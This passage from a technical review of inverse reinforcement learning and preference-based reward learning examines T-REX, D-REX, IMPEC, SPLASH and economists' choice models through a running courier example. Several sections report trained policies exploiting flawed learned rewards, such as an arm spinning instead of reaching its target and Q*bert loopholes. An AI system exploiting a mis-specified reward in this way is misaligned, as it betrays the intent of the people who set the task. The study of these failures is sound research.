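The threshold ζ sets how closely the actions must match. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If zₙ encoded everything the demonstrator did, the match would be perfect but uninformative.

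The size of zₙ means something only if its effect on the reward has a fixed scale. Otherwise, the program could halve every zₙ and double its effect. Benac and colleagues therefore use

reward in trajectory n = r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

where r is a reward shared by all trajectories, x is the recorded state and a is the action. Each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded states, and κ is close to 1 near that point and fades with distance. The adjustments can therefore make an action more or less attractive in particular situations. The algorithm first fits r with no adjustments. It then freezes r and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size in place of a strict threshold.

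The tests used three navigation tasks, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive-care records. The records cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure, divided into about 100,000 hourly steps. At each step, the doctors gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid some of the recorded variables from the algorithm to vary how much information was missing. The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information matters.

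| Data | Information available | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Position; one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Position; one hidden fact controls two choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Position; two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
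| Cancer simulator | Three variables | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew when Benac and colleagues hid useful information and barely changed when they hid variables that predicted little. In the navigation tasks, the adjustments were concentrated where the hidden facts mattered. This is good evidence that the size of the adjustments tracks missing information when the demonstrators are close to optimal.

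The high match rates are weaker evidence. In the intensive-care test, the algorithm had 30 points and four actions, so it could adjust up to 120 numbers to fit each stay's own decisions, of which there were about 59 on average. The size penalty pushes most of these numbers towards zero, but matching 90% of the actions used in the fit is still much easier than predicting 90% of a new patient's treatments. Nobody knows how much relevant information the full records leave out, so the figure of 5.63 cannot be checked against a true value.

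If we start from the courier's true weights, the smallest adjustment that makes C as good as B is 0.4, but the school actually reduced B's return by 1.6. The method would also find 0.4 for the courier who takes C by mistake, because her mistake lowers her return by that amount. The result therefore depends on trusting the demonstrator, as Benac and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the method doesn't recover the missing information. The algorithm fits the shared reward before adding any adjustments, so it wouldn't correct a distortion that a confounder caused in that reward.

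### Margin and ranking losses with confounded comparisons

Apart from Bareinboim and colleagues' analysis of Syed and Schapire's game, none of these works examines margin methods, and none proves how confounded comparisons affect a ranking loss. The following results are inferences from the courier example and may not hold generally.

Suppose an optimal courier uses B on ordinary days and C on school days. If one day in five is a school day, the soft-margin program, with the same settings as for the noisy courier, returns (1, 1), and her trips along C have no effect on the result. If the log covers mostly afternoons and three days in five are school days, it returns (−0.4, 0.2), which implies that she dislikes speed. Hidden causes don't change this program's answer while they explain a minority of trips, but they determine it once they explain more than half. Maximum-entropy estimates instead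 change gradually as that share grows.

For rankings, the effect depends on what the judge knows. Suppose the recorded trips cover all three routes on both kinds of day, and the school lets out on one day in five. The courier compares equal numbers of trips from each pair of routes, remembers whether the school was letting out on each trip, and makes Bradley-Terry errors with β = 1. The learner sees only the logged scores. The logistic loss gives weights of about (0.28, 0.47), so care appears to count 1.7 times as much as speed. A hinge loss with a margin of 1 gives (0.33, 0.67), but it gives the same weights when the school is left out of the example, so its error comes from the loss function.

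If the judge sees only the log, the school can't affect the ranking. If such a judge shares the courier's weights and makes the same kind of errors, minimizing the logistic loss on the judge's ranking would give the weights (0.6, 0.8). A less informed judge can therefore provide better evidence about the weights. Both sets of logistic weights put B first among the three original routes, but only with the weights from the less informed judge's ranking would a planner do as the courier would and choose the new route with scores (4, 2) over C.

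## Simulation experiments in which the true reward is known

We invented the courier example and know its true weights, so we can calculate the regret from each mistaken inference. Researchers do the same on a larger scale with video games and simulated robots. They hide the true score from the learner, let it infer a reward from demonstrations, and train a policy on that reward. They then use the hidden score to measure how good the policy is and whether the inferred reward ranks behaviour correctly.

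The demonstrators in these tests are less realistic than the tasks. Most are programs whose training was stopped early, or fully trained programs with random actions mixed in. Their mistakes come from too little training or from chance, whereas a person may also have fixed habits, overlook the same option every time, or pursue a goal that nobody recorded. In most tests, experimenters also use the true reward to rank the demonstrations.

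### T-REX on robots and video games

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The researchers trained an agent on the true reward for 500 steps, saved a copy every five steps, and recorded a run by each copy. T-REX received only some of the worst recordings. Its reward networks learned from 5,000 random pairs of snippets. The table gives the distance each robot travelled.

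| Robot and recordings used | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, later recordings ranked higher | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
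| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight tests. The exception was Ant with 40 recordings, which covered less than a seventh of the distance covered in its best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward's predictions followed the true returns less closely for Ant than for the other robots. Hopper performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah, given only the nine worst recordings, learned to crawl like the demonstrator but faster. It still covered only about a quarter of the distance it could have. In most tests, ranking the recordings by age worked about as well as ranking them by true return.

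The Atari experiments used 12 recordings of partly trained agents playing each of eight games, with the score and number of lives covered up so that the network couldn't read them. A repeat of the test used rankings from crowd workers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
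| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Each T-REX figure is the average score from the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

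The accuracy of the workers' ranking is a poor predictor of T-REX's performance. Workers got 37% of the Beam Rider pairs wrong, yet T-REX did slightly better with their ranking than with the true one. They were right more often about Pong, but T-REX lost that game by more points than the best demonstrator did. For Enduro, they ranked 58.6% of pairs correctly, which is below the range of 63% to 88% that Brown and colleagues give in their main text. Brown and colleagues blame noisy labels for T-REX's failure on Enduro.

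T-REX scored zero on Hero even with a perfect ranking. In Hero, the player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. It beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 to the novice's 4,210 at Video Pinball. But it scored 551 at Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360, and zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, both games combine mazes with several competing aims.

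To measure the effect of ranking errors more precisely, Brown and colleagues sorted the nine worst Hopper recordings by true return and randomly swapped neighbours. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine recordings form. A few swaps between neighbours mostly misorder recordings of similar quality.

Later work builds on T-REX. *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX loss to a ranked part of a larger, fixed dataset. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) learns a reward for business software agents from rankings that a language model can supply. It argues that the model's scores needn't be very precise, and cites the 2019 paper for T-REX's tolerance of noise. But randomly swapped rankings don't represent consistent mistakes well, such as those of a judge who always favours longer answers.

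### D-REX and its rankings by noise

Brown and colleagues gave D-REX a single 1,000-step recording for each robot and ten recordings for each game, from which it produced 100 ranked runs. They also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step to check whether D-REX had learned anything beyond staying alive.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | Agent rewarded only for staying alive |
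|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | Not reported |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | Not reported |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, but these results come from the best of three training runs. The Hopper policy was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 1,574 between attempts.

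The last column shows that staying alive is enough to beat the best demonstration at Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so a learner could do well at these games while knowing almost nothing about how they award points. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because a player can prolong them indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX scored well on both, which is good evidence that it learned something about the games beyond how to stay alive.

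Pong is the exception among the games, because D-REX did worse there than its demonstrations, its own cloned policy and even the agent rewarded only for staying alive. The example of the courier who usually takes C shows that ranking by noise can also go wrong when the cloned policy regularly takes bad actions. Kim and colleagues say that their counterexample to ranking methods, which leaves out some comparisons, also applies to D-REX. It fits D-REX better than T-REX, because D-REX never compares two runs with the same amount of noise.

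*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, raises two further objections. The first is that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. The second, which also applies to T-REX, is that a policy optimised against a fixed learned reward may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward could be wrong.

### Rewards that pass the preference test and fail in use

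Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this second problem in detail in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their main tests used three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded its runs with random actions mixed in at six levels, from 0% to 100%. In each pair of runs, they labeled the one with the higher true return as better. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which form 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward network on these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX, then tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for the same number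 of steps.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward's total for the first policy | Learned reward's total for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

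The learner had far more comparisons than T-REX, all of them correct, and its inputs included everything the true reward depended on. The learned rewards ranked new pairs almost perfectly, yet the policies trained on them mostly failed. The last two columns show that the failing policy has a higher total learned reward than the successful one, so the failure can't be explained by reinforcement learning not finding a good policy.

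The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of touching the target. In Feeding, the network had learned to reward a low value of mouth position minus spoon position, or something close to it, when it should have rewarded a small distance between the two in either direction. In almost all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a lower value also means a smaller distance. A policy trained on this reward has an incentive to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

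More comparisons helped in some tasks but not all. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%, while in Itch Scratching it stayed below 2%. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 because the arm spun faster.

### Why optimisation exposes the error

A reward can pass the preference test and still fail, as a small change to the courier example shows. Suppose the learned reward has the courier's true weights but adds a spurious bonus of 0.1 for every tree along the route. The recorded trips on A, B and C each passed between zero and three trees.

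1. On the recorded trips, the bonus is never more than 0.3. The smallest gap between two routes is 0.4, so the bonus never changes which of two routes scores higher.
2. The held-out comparisons come from the same kinds of trips. The learned reward ranks every pair of different routes correctly, and its test accuracy is 100%.
3. A planner isn't limited to the recorded trips. It searches all the roads in town for the highest predicted reward, and finds a slow, careless road through a park, with scores of (1, 1) and 50 trees.
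4. The learned reward gives this road 0.6 + 0.8 + 5 = 6.4 and gives B at most 4.5. The planner takes the park road, which has a true reward of 1.4, and its regret is 2.8.

The test trips had too few trees to reveal the error. Reacher failed in the same way. In the training data, states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning the arm produces speeds far above any in the recordings, so even this small weight adds a large amount to the learned reward.

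Tien and colleagues measured the effect with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that, like STARC, ignores differences such as scale and potential shaping. EPIC depends on the states used for the comparison. Tien and colleagues compared a small reward network with a larger one. On states from the training data, the larger network was closer to the true reward, at 0.210 compared with 0.233. On states that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598, so someone who had only the training data would have picked the wrong network.

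### Distractors, noisy judges and hidden features

Tien and colleagues then tested what made these failures more likely, starting with distractor features, which are recorded quantities that the true reward doesn't use. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading quantity was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The true reward does depend on that position, but the network had learned the wrong relationship. Removing distractors also requires knowing in advance which features matter, which is part of what the learner is meant to find out.

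The second test used four simulated judges, each less reliable in a different way. The first made Bradley-Terry errors with β = 1, the second gave slightly less weight to earlier steps, the third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high, and for the first and third judges it was at least as high as with perfect labels. A reward with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

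In one set of these tests, the Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, and adding more comparisons seemed to make the policy worse. T-REX had still worked on Hopper with about 15% of pairs mislabelled. The tasks, data and types of error all differ, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but 15% isn't a safe limit for ranking methods in general.

Next, they hid information about the food in the Feeding task from the reward network, but the judge still used it. A policy trained on the resulting reward succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe the food. The corresponding figure in the main test was 60.3%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.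 This matches the courier example, in which the judge knew about the school and the learner saw only the log.

Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with a perfect judge, no distractors, more data and a larger network. The true reward requires the tool to touch the right place, move between touches and not press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to compute this reward, but it didn't learn to combine them correctly. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched, though supplying such a feature already specifies much of the task.

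Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was a penalty, estimated by a separate network, for reaching states unlike those in the training data. Performance got worse because the policy exploited this network's errors too. The second was to collect new comparisons during training. In the courier example, a single comparison between B and the park road would show that the tree bonus was wrong. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, labelled comparisons of these runs with each other and with the older runs, and continued training. The learned reward still had a very low test error, and the policy still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and other ways of choosing comparisons might work better.

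### Choosing more informative comparisons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for a better way to choose comparisons from a fixed set of recordings. They designed six small grid tasks with spurious features. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In most good recordings the agent stops at the goal, so a learner may conclude that calm water matters and reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, a misleading pattern holds 90% of the time during training but not at test time. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow during training. Poor runs made up at most 10% of the recordings, because real datasets tend to contain few serious failures.

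Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recordings and extends it as follows:

1. Estimate how uncertain the reward network is about its own weights.
2. Pick the recording whose place in the list would reduce this uncertainty most.
3. Find its place by asking a judge to compare it with a few recordings already on the list.
4. Infer its order relative to all the others, add these comparisons to the training data, and repeat.

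A list of 15 recordings without ties has 16 possible places for a new one. Four well-chosen questions are enough to find the right place, and they provide 15 comparisons.

| Task | Average return, standard method | Average return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal with the glass of water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| The same, with moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| The same, with lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
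| Cross lava to a goal that is usually in one place | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key that is usually yellow | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door that is usually in the upper wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The evidence is suggestive but weak. These results are averages of five runs, and only one of the differences would pass the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how often each method learned the spurious goal. In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with the standard method (p = 0.082).

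Chen and colleagues also gave the standard method more data. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, and became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only the 150 comparisons IMPEC started with. IMPEC also asked 150 more questions to build its list, so it used a fifth as many questions in total. They kept label errors rare and say that IMPEC may be sensitive to them. A wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong part of the list, and every comparison inferred from its position may then be wrong too.

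Another approach is to ask judges for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) confirms that distractors can still mislead rewards learned from comparisons. Its method, ReCouPLe, trains the reward network to base each preference on the reason the judge gave rather than on other differences between the two runs. If the courier said she preferred B "because it's safer", the learner could attribute her preference to care rather than to the trees. The paper reports significantly less causal confusion than with existing methods. The method depends on judges giving accurate reasons.

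### SPLASH and games that a team can lose

D-REX shares T-REX's assumption that later stages of a game are better. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) tested it on capture the flag, where a team's position can also get worse. Two boats on each side try to seize the other team's flag and bring it home, and a team's score is its captures minus its opponents'.

A cloned policy might lose one game by one flag and, with more noise, lose another by three. D-REX correctly ranks the first game higher. But when it compares snippets from the two games, the snippet from the better game starts at the same time as the other or later. D-REX can therefore rank the end of the first game, when the team is a flag behind, above the start of the second, when the score is level. Training on many such pairs teaches the network to reward falling behind.

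SPLASH makes several changes to D-REX. It compares whole games, keeping one moment in every 40, so that the learner never compares the end of one game with the start of another. It discards any pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result. The reward must be higher in the final state of a win, and lower in the final state of a loss, than in the starting state of a game. Another term in the loss function discourages sudden jumps in the reward.

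The demonstrations were 50 games in which a person controlled one team of boats with commands such as "attack" and "guard", winning 47 of them. A policy cloned from these commands won 99 of 100 games against a scripted opponent. A policy cloned from the boats' low-level movements in the same games won only two.

Crowley and colleagues trained SPLASH and D-REX rewards on games in which at least half of the cloned policy's commands were random, leaving out games with a score above 2. They then used the rewards to predict the results of better games. SPLASH's predictions were much closer to the true scores than D-REX's. Within a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated without a clear pattern.

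The comparison isn't quite equal, because SPLASH uses the game's score to remove misleading pairs and D-REX doesn't. Crowley and colleagues argue that a rough measure of success is often easy to define. This may be true of games, but it is less likely for a task in which the values themselves are unclear. They also ran three games with real boats on the Charles River, which ended in a win, a loss and a tie, but the boats used the cloned policy, so the games didn't test the learned reward. Crowley and colleagues leave training a policy on that reward for future work. Their evidence is therefore of the same kind as the preference test that Tien and colleagues' rewards passed before failing in use.

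### High scores and recovered rewards

Policies trained on many different rewards can score very highly at Q\*bert, even when those rewards are wrong. T-REX scored 40 times as much as its best demonstration, yet Brown and colleagues found that its learned reward predicted true returns poorly. The policy scored repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration included. D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The agent rewarded only for staying alive scored 20 times as much as D-REX's best demonstration.

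A policy can also score badly when the learned reward is roughly right. Tien and colleagues repeated their test on HalfCheetah. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the true reward had a total learned reward of 816, while the policy trained on the learned reward had only 191. The learned reward was therefore higher for the better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found a policy that good. Tien and colleagues attribute the more accurate reward to the simplicity of the task, because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX and D-REX also had some of their clearest successes on HalfCheetah, and these may not carry over to rewards that depend on several things.

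Checking a learned reward against true returns gives more direct evidence than a score, but the result depends on which behaviour the researcher includes. For D-REX, Brown and colleagues used the demonstrations, noisy copies of them, and runs by agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. Crowley and colleagues used games played by humans and by the cloned policy. None of this behaviour was optimised for the learned reward, so the checks could miss errors like the courier's tree bonus. Tien and colleagues' comparison is stricter because it includes a policy trained on the learned reward and checks whether the learned reward ranks that policy above one trained on the true reward.

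## Studies of recorded human choices

When researchers infer a reward from real people's choices, they can test whether it predicts choices they held back, whether it still predicts well when conditions change, and whether it agrees with what people say about themselves. They can't compare it with the true reward, which Tien and colleagues could do for their simulated robots.

Held-out prediction is the easiest of these tests to run, but its accuracy can be hard to interpret. Suppose the courier follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and a researcher predicts that she will take the highest-scoring route, B, every day. She takes B on 49% of days, so even predictions from her true weights are correct only 49% of the time. Weights of (0.8, 0.6) also favour B, so their accuracy is the same. Comparing predicted probabilities with how often she takes each route would distinguish the two sets of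 weights, but many studies report only the share of correct predictions.

A change in conditions, such as the removal of one option, can distinguish more clearly between models that explain the same recorded choices. But this tests the models only under the change that happened, and a model that mistakes a habit for a value can still predict the new choices correctly if the habit persists.

Asking the courier why she took C might show that she did so out of habit. However, she may not know the reason or may not want to give it, and as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, answers are also behaviour.

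Matching human performance is weaker evidence about values than any of these tests. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 study by Remonda and colleagues in which racing programs, rewarded for fast laps, matched human speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way from human drivers.

### Driving styles and taxi records

In their driving study, Abbeel and Ng state what the driver was trying to do, so readers can compare the inferred weights with those aims. One of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could use any of three lanes or leave the road on either side. There were 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of matching feature expectations, they inspected the resulting policies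 and picked one for each style.

| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learned policy | Time in right lane, driver | Time in right lane, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
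| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

The weights on collisions agree well with the driver's aims. They are negative for the two careful styles, positive for the two aggressive ones and close to zero when the driver ignored other cars. The lane weights are less reliable. In the middle-lane style, the driver had no stated preference between the left and right lanes, but the weights were −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right. Abbeel and Ng find the weights generally intuitive but say that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

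The study shows that the method can reproduce several styles from very little data. It doesn't test whether the weights would work on a different road, and its only driver also helped design the experiment.

Castro and colleagues used location records from taxi drivers at work in Hangzhou, China. The data covered 5,000 taxis for a year, logged about once a minute, and they used the weekdays of a single month. They ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger and chose ten taxis for each of three ranks. Their model had 4,406 weights, one for each direction of each road segment. This was too many for their computers, so they divided the city into areas, applied their ordinal-regression method to each one and combined the results.

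They used these weights to calculate each road's value for finding passengers. Hospitals, bus stations and the airport scored highly, although the best drivers spent little time at the airport. Mountain roads and the city centre scored poorly. Castro and colleagues explain the centre's low score by citing an earlier finding that successful drivers don't always go where demand is highest, because traffic there is often heavy.

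These results are plausible, but a different map might have seemed just as reasonable. Castro and colleagues count a high score for busy hospitals and a low score for the busy centre as successes, but they report no test on held-out data. They could have checked, for example, whether drivers who followed the map found passengers sooner the next month.

The ranking may reflect working hours as well as skill. A driver who works during rush hour may have less empty time than an equally skilled driver on the night shift, and Castro and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences between times of day. The researchers also chose the goal themselves, so a driver who values short shifts or quiet roads could rank low while getting what they want.

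### What economists fix in advance

Rawat and Rust describe the standard model of dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning. The reward for action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person knows about and the economist doesn't, such as a street market on route B. If these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice takes the Boltzmann form.

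The courier's choice probabilities are therefore the same whether she makes random mistakes or responds to shocks, but the effect of replacing her with a machine isn't. With β = 1, random mistakes reduce her average daily reward to 3.89. If she is responding to shocks that average zero, she picks the best route each day with the shocks included, and her average is

log(exp(3.2) + exp(4.2) + exp(3.8)) = 4.91.

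A machine that always takes B earns 4.2. It would do better than the courier who makes mistakes but worse than the one who knows about the shocks.

To estimate r, an economist tries a set of parameters, solves the decision process and calculates how likely the recorded choices would be. The economist repeats this with other sets to find the parameters that make those choices most likely. Solving the whole process for each set is slow. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method avoids this by first measuring how often people take each action in each state. The economist uses these frequencies to calculate the value of future choices once, before searching for the parameters.

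The records alone can't determine everything in the model. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards, 180 independent transition probabilities and a discount factor to find, while the policy supplies only ten independent numbers. Economists therefore often fix three things in advance:

- **The discount factor.** They usually assume a value, although the data can reveal it under some restrictions on the reward.
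- **People's beliefs.** They assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities.
- **Part of the reward.** They either describe the reward with a small number of parameters or assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, called an anchor action.

Without restrictions on the reward, an economist could set the reward for each action in a state to the logarithm of the proportion of times the person takes it there. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0 and future values don't affect the comparison between actions. The model then reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly, whatever the person's real reward.

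Assuming a known reward for one action, called an anchor action, removes this freedom, but the assumed reward can be wrong. In the example of the courier who drives between a depot and a hospital, with γ = 0.9, an economist who assumes that waiting has zero reward in both places infers a reward of 9 for setting off from the depot and 0 for setting off from the hospital.

Suppose she actually enjoys waiting at the hospital, which is worth 1 to her each time, and earns 10 for setting off back to the depot. Her behaviour would be the same, so the economist would infer the same reward of 9. If the hospital road then closed and every attempt brought her straight back to the depot, the model would predict that she keeps setting off and earns 9 each time, when she would actually earn nothing.

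Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who identified important classes of predictions that are the same under every reward consistent with the data. An economist can therefore sometimes predict the effect of a change without knowing the person's true reward.

### Testing predictions in the field

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) applied these ideas to readers of serialized fiction. In their model, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a reader decides after each episode whether to continue. The anchor action is leaving, which ends the process and is assumed to be worth zero. This assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that a courier gets nothing from waiting. A neural network uses the text of the episodes to estimate how much different readers value continuing.

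Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to compare ways of charging. They found that when readers are willing to pay a lot, free access helps them get through weak episodes and can increase their later purchases. According to the model, it is better to make weaker episodes free and charge for the most engaging ones.

According to Rawat and Rust, both this study and one by Todd and Wolpin (2006) tested their models with field experiments. Each model was estimated on a control group and accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group. This is much better evidence than fitting past choices, because the data used to estimate the model didn't include the change. But the test still measures only what people do, and two different rewards could predict the same response to one experiment.

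The Google Maps project had far more data, but its reported improvement is evidence about recommended routes, not about how travellers would respond to a new toll or road.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Assuming rational expectations can make a false belief look like a preference. Suppose the courier wrongly believes that traffic has reduced route B's speed score from 3 to 2. Under her true weights, she expects 3.6 from B and 3.8 from C, so she takes C. An economist who assumes that she knows the real speed will conclude that she gives care at least twice as much weight as speed.

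An unrecorded school on route B led to the same wrong inference, but in that case the courier was right to take C. Here she is mistaken, and B would earn her 4.2. A machine given both her values and the real traffic conditions should take B.

If economists know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assume that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing is worth 0. After placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

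This works because few people would dispute the goal of tennis. If a player were also trying to save energy for a later match, a researcher using the method could mistake that aim for a false belief. When both the goal and the beliefs are uncertain, researchers need other evidence, such as what people say they expect to happen.

Hoiles and colleagues (2020) considered another explanation, that people don't always gather all the relevant information because doing so takes effort. Their method infers this effort together with the reward, and they used it to study comments on YouTube.

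Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, even though they contain no explicit model of beliefs. They also say there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise perfectly, or on telling whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

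### Learning what values mean and how much they count

Most of these methods describe a person with a single reward function. A neural network can predict someone's choices without showing whether they care about comfort, money or time. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) try to learn a reward made up of named values.

They separate what a value means from how much it counts. The meaning is the value's grounding, a function that scores each option by how well it serves that value. A person's value system is the set of weights they give to these scores. For a train journey, the total is

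w₁ × (time score) + w₂ × (cost score) + w₃ × (comfort score),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Two people can agree that a direct train is more comfortable but disagree about how much comfort matters.

The model assumes that everyone shares the same groundings. It then looks for a small number of groups whose members have similar weights. The algorithm combines neural networks with clustering:

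1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
2. Adjust the groundings and weights to fit the choices better, using the Bradley-Terry model, while pushing the two most similar groups apart.
3. Increase the penalty for incorrect groundings if they agree with the value comparisons less often than in the best solution so far.
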